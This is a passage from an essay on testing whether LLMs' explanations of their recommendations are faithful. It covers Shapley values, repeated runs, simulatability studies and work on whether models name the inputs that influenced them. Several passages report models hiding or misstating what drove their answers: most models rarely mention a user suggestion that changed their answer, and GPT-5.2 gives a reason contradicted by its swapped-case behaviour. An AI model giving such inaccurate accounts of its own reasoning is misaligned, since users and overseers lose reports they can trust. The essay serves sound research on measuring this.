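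Separate runs also provide the intervals. With five runs, a 95% interval for a film's value is the mean plus or minus 1.24 times the standard deviation between runs. If that standard deviation is 0.10, the interval is ±0.12, and 20 runs would narrow it to about ±0.05. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for finding the causes of failures by LLM agents, similarly treats every outcome as a distribution with a confidence interval. It also tests its estimates on artificial cases with known causes. A tester who plans to sample coalitions from long lists can likewise check the sampled estimates against exact values on lists of six films, where the exact calculation is feasible.

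Repeated runs need to be close together in time, because providers can change a model without announcing it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reporting the model version, configuration and date, and archiving the raw outputs. Other researchers can then recalculate the scores from the archive, using a different cutoff or value function, without sending any prompts.

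The explanation should stay the same in all runs, so that any change in its score comes from the Shapley values. GPT-4o's ranking of the items can also vary, which the tester can measure separately by repeating the ranking for the same explanation. The study can report how many explanations reach 0.5 in every run, how many never do, and how many change from run to run. It should also report how many items cross the 0.1 cutoff between runs. An explanation whose interval includes 0.5 should count as undecided.

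## Does agreement with Shapley values show that an explanation is faithful?

An explanation can match the Shapley values in every run and still misdescribe how the model reached its recommendation. Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that CC-SHAP and the earlier tests measure only self-consistency, meaning how well a model's explanations agree with its answers. Their argument also applies to Silva's test.

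### Why consistency is not enough

Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a faithful explanation has to reflect the process behind the model's output, which existing tests don't examine. Testers only compare the model's outputs on chosen inputs, and these outputs can be consistent even if different processes produce them. A model that has learned to imitate both answers and explanations might produce the two separately, possibly without using any of the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Testers who see only outputs can't distinguish this model from one whose explanations reflect its choices. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore conclude that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

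Suppose two LLMs give identical replies to all 64 coalitions of a user's six films. One connects *Thelma & Louise* with *The Godfather* because both are about people who break the law, and the other because both titles often appeared in the same lists of classics in its training data. The Shapley values are the same for both models, since they depend only on the replies. The explanation "you liked *Thelma & Louise*, which is also about outlaws" therefore gets the same score for both, but it is faithful only for the first.

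This argument is much stronger against claims about the model's reasoning than against claims about which items mattered. "Liking *Thelma & Louise* made this recommendation more likely" describes how the recommendation depends on the list, which we can test directly with the 64 replies. The remark about outlaws describes what the model did with the film, which we can't confirm from the replies.

Parcalabescu and Frank add that any favourable result is temporary, because the tester may not yet have found the change to the input that exposes an inconsistency. Their example is research on whether one sentence follows from another, where it took researchers some time to notice that trained systems could answer correctly without the sentence the answer was supposed to depend on. With six films, the exact Shapley calculation reduces this problem because it covers every possible deletion, though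 it doesn't cover other films, another order or different wording.

Examining the model's internals might provide better evidence, but Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that it is unclear how much the parameters used for the answer and the explanation can differ before the explanation becomes unfaithful. Even if both used the same parameters, that wouldn't prove the explanation is faithful, since a model could use the same parameters to give contradictory answers.

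They also point to the large differences between test results for the same models, but this is weaker support than the argument itself. Some tests examine explanations written after the answer and others examine reasoning written before it, so a model could meet one requirement of faithfulness and fail another. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, because the earlier tests' results varied considerably when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests three times on one task.

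### Faithful explanations can fail

An explanation doesn't have to pass Silva's test to be faithful. It can be true and still score badly because it describes influence differently from Shapley values.

A faithful explanation can score badly if it names a shared theme instead of titles, as in "you like films about people on the wrong side of the law". Even if that theme led the model to recommend *The Godfather*, title matching finds no citations, so recall is 0 and precision is undefined. GPT-4o's ranking might recover *Thelma & Louise* from the description, but the score then depends on which films GPT-4o matches to it. The tester can check the claim more directly by replacing *Thelma & Louise* with ten other films about outlaws, one at a time, and then with ten films on other subjects, which takes 20 more recommendation prompts. If *The Godfather* usually stays in the recommendations with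 the first ten and drops out with the second ten, the theme probably matters.

An explanation can also be true but score poorly if it names only one of several interchangeable films. Suppose any one of three liked films is enough for the recommendation, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. "Because you liked A" is true in the sense that A alone would have been enough, but its recall is only 1/3. If GPT-4o ranks A first, the weighted coverage can range from 0.33 to 0.61, so the explanation could pass or fail Silva's 0.5 mark depending on where GPT-4o ranks the two films it doesn't mention.

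An explanation can be right to cite an item even if the item's Shapley value is negative. *Terminator 2* has a value of −15/60 for *The Godfather*. If removing *Terminator 2* from the full list of six films makes *The Godfather* disappear from the recommendations, that comparison contributes +10/60, and comparisons using shorter lists could still contribute −25/60. Mixtral would then have been right that the user got *The Godfather* because of *Terminator 2*, in the sense that it would not have appeared otherwise. We could check whether this happened by looking at Mixtral's stored reply to the other five films.

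CC-SHAP can produce false alarms too. Parcalabescu and Frank consider an explanation faithful only if the input tokens contribute similarly to the answer and to the explanation. But these contributions can differ because the explanation is accurate. For example, if the explanation "*Thelma & Louise* mattered most, and *Charlie's Angels* made no difference" is true, then *Charlie's Angels* influences the explanation, which names it, but not the recommendation.

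### Checking the Shapley values

Scoring an explanation against Shapley values also assumes that the values are sound. A common check is to remove the items with high values and see how much the output changes. *FairFRESH* applies this check to the five components of its food recommender. Across 500 households, the components' Shapley values had a correlation of 0.763 with the utility lost when each component was removed. But the check removes components in the same way as the value function does, so *FairFRESH* claims only that the values agree with the system's own behaviour under removal, not that they are causally faithful in a stronger sense.

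Checking Shapley values against the loss from removing one component from the full system is partly circular, because that loss is also a term in the component's Shapley value. With five components, the term has 1/5 of the weight. The Banzhaf index, a related measure that weights all coalitions equally, gives it only 1/16, and its correlation with the loss is lower, at 0.597. The difference in weights may explain part of the difference in correlation. Leave-one-out would have a correlation of 1 because it is the loss itself, even though it gives no credit to interchangeable items. A high correlation therefore can't show that Shapley values are the better measure, although a low one might reveal a programming error or a poor estimate.

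A tester can avoid the circularity by using cases whose cause is known in advance. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* describes a simple version, called white-box recovery, for the place recommender RecPIE. The researchers picked four cases where the reason for the recommendation seemed obvious. In one, the user's last five visits include Joy Sushi and Yugen Ramen, and the recommendation is Gochi Japanese Fusion Tapas. In another, the user has been to Burger King and Panda Express and gets McDonald's. An explanation passes if it mentions at least one of the relevant places. RecPIE and the four methods it was compared with passed every time, so the paper treats the result as a basic sanity check.

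The idea is good, but the researchers only inferred the causes in these cases by common sense, which is also what makes an explanation plausible. If a recommender suggested McDonald's only because it is popular, an explanation that cited Burger King would still pass. Another result in the same paper also suggests that a pass may mean little. PETER, one of the four other methods, passed every case, but across the test data, removing the places its explanations mentioned changed its predictions only 1.04 times as much as removing other places.

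The tester could plant a cause that nobody could guess by adding an arbitrary rule to the recommendation prompt, such as "recommend *Finding Nemo* to anyone who likes *Terminator 2*". If the model follows the rule and never recommends *Finding Nemo* otherwise, *Terminator 2* should have a Shapley value of 1 and the other five films 0. If the rule accepts either of two films, each of the two should have 1/2. Other values would mean that the model didn't follow the rule or that the calculation contains an error.

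The planted rule can also test the scoring. If the explanation prompt omits the rule, the model has no information about why it recommended *Finding Nemo*, so its explanations should score no better than chance. If they score higher, the scoring rewards good guesses. If the explanation prompt includes the rule, explanations that cite only *Terminator 2* should get the highest score. A tester with an open model could instead train it to follow the rule, which would put the cause into its parameters. This would be closer to how a model normally comes to associate two films, but it takes more work.

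### Does the explanation help predict the model's behaviour?

Some tests of explanations need no Shapley values. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. In their experiment, an LLM answers a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second LLM, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and predicts what the first will say about a similar patient. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

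gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative gain means they mislead.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, with five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases. The pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. In six of these, each pair consisted of two real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the odd inputs that random edits can create. Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas.

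Some explanations misled the predictors. For the ten models with published figures, all five predictors were wrong in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases even though they had the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

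This test can give credit to explanations that Silva's title matching misses. A predictor can use "you like films about outlaws" even though it names no title, as long as the predictor knows which films are about outlaws. A tester with the 64 stored replies could run the test without sending any more recommendation prompts. Removing one or two of the six films gives 21 shorter lists, and for each list the predictor would say whether *The Godfather* is still recommended. The test would be uninformative if *The Godfather* is still recommended for almost every list, because the predictor could then be right nearly every time without the explanation.

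### Would another model's explanation do as well?

Silva's second prompt already contains the recommended title, so the model could guess which films on the list go with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo must have done something like this in the user study when it wrote reasons for randomly drawn films. A guessed explanation, such as "because you liked *Thelma & Louise*", can still be true. But guesses are likely to be wrong when a model's behaviour is surprising, which is when a user most needs an explanation.

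A useful control is to give the same list and title to a different LLM, ask it for the reason, and score both explanations against the same Shapley values. If the other model scores equally well, a good score isn't evidence that the recommender's explanation draws on information about its own choice that other models lack. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar control in their prediction test, replacing each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gain for the top three models in each family.

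| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than those from other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of some privileged self-knowledge. But other models' explanations achieved about nine tenths of the gain, so most of what made the explanations useful did not require self-knowledge. Part of the remaining advantage may come from the reasoning that some models write before they answer, although Gemma 3, which doesn't do this, also had an advantage.

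In that experiment, each model gave its answer and explanation in the same reply. Silva uses separate prompts, so the model can't refer back to any earlier reasoning, and its advantage over an outsider could be even smaller. However, Herrewijnen and colleagues consider it essential for faithfulness to separate the decision from the explanation, as Silva does, because asking for a reason can change the decision. A tester who prefers a single prompt has to ask for an explanation in all 64 runs, or the Shapley values will be based on choices made under different instructions.

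### Does the model name what influenced it?

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models say when outside information changed their answer. For example, a model gets a trivia question along with an answer suggested by the user, and must end its reply with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none". The researchers then ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but repeats that answer in at most one of the four reruns. They count it as non-influential if the model originally gave a different answer, or if it gives the suggested answer in at least three reruns. They don't score the remaining cases.

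The main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of two rates: how often the model mentions influential information, and how often it omits non-influential information. A model that always mentions the suggestion scores 0.50, and so does one that never mentions it, so balanced accuracy, unlike recall, doesn't reward mentioning everything.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did better, naming it in 55% of the cases where it had changed the answer and 23% of the cases where it had not.

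Training can improve these results considerably. Zhou and colleagues trained each of four open models on its own replies, correcting only the final line to match the measured influence. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86, while the same training with shuffled corrections left it at chance. Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning did not help users either, because it scored 0.74 in its reasoning but still 0.50 in its final answer.

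These results show that models can learn to report which parts of their input influence their answers. They don't show that models observe their own processing, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that they do. Zhou and colleagues define influence by whether information changes the answer, so information that only reinforces an answer counts as non-influential. The definition would also need adapting for film lists, because a liked film doesn't state an answer the way a suggestion does. The closest equivalent is leave-one-out, which removes one film at a time and checks how the recommendation changes.

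This version would treat interchangeable films very differently from Silva's test. Suppose liking either film A or film B is enough to produce the recommendation, and the explanation is "because you liked A".

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Citations compared with Shapley values | precision 1, recall 1/2 |
| Removal of A from the full list | citing A is an error, because the recommendation stays |
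| Prediction for A alone, B alone and the empty list | right for A and the empty list, wrong for B |

The explanation "either A or B would have been enough" predicts all three replies correctly and has a recall of 1, but the removal test would count it as wrong about both films.

### Do such tests suit LLMs at all?

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for LLMs' explanations of their own outputs. In their view, LLMs violate three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified behind such tests: that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it makes similar decisions, and that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. They point out that an LLM's output can vary between identical runs, that it is sensitive to wording, and that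 it may be based on what the model learned in training instead of on the input. For example, some models still predict the sentiment of a text after all the words that express sentiment are removed.

The last objection is weaker than it looks. If removing the words an explanation cites doesn't change the answer, the explanation may well be unfaithful, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves acknowledge, and in that case the test has correctly detected the problem. Shapley values also don't require films to contribute independently, because they measure each film's effect in every combination with the others.

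Mayne and colleagues' February results answer some of the other objections. To measure the effect of random variation, they collected many answers to each question from two models and calculated the gain that a perfect predictor could achieve. This maximum was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains only a minority of the shortfall. The overall conclusion also stayed the same when they varied the prompts, and using real records reduces the risk that models react to artificial inputs.

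Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the February paper but don't discuss its results. They leave out simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict a model's behavior, because they consider it based on faithfulness and plausibility. Their criticism is a good reason to repeat prompts, vary the wording and use realistic inputs, but it doesn't show that every existing test is unsuitable.

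The February results are limited too, because they come from questions with two possible answers and none of the datasets involves recommending films. They are also averages, which Mayne and colleagues warn may not be enough where every explanation has to be reliable. A model whose explanations help on average can still give a user a misleading reason for recommending *The Godfather*.
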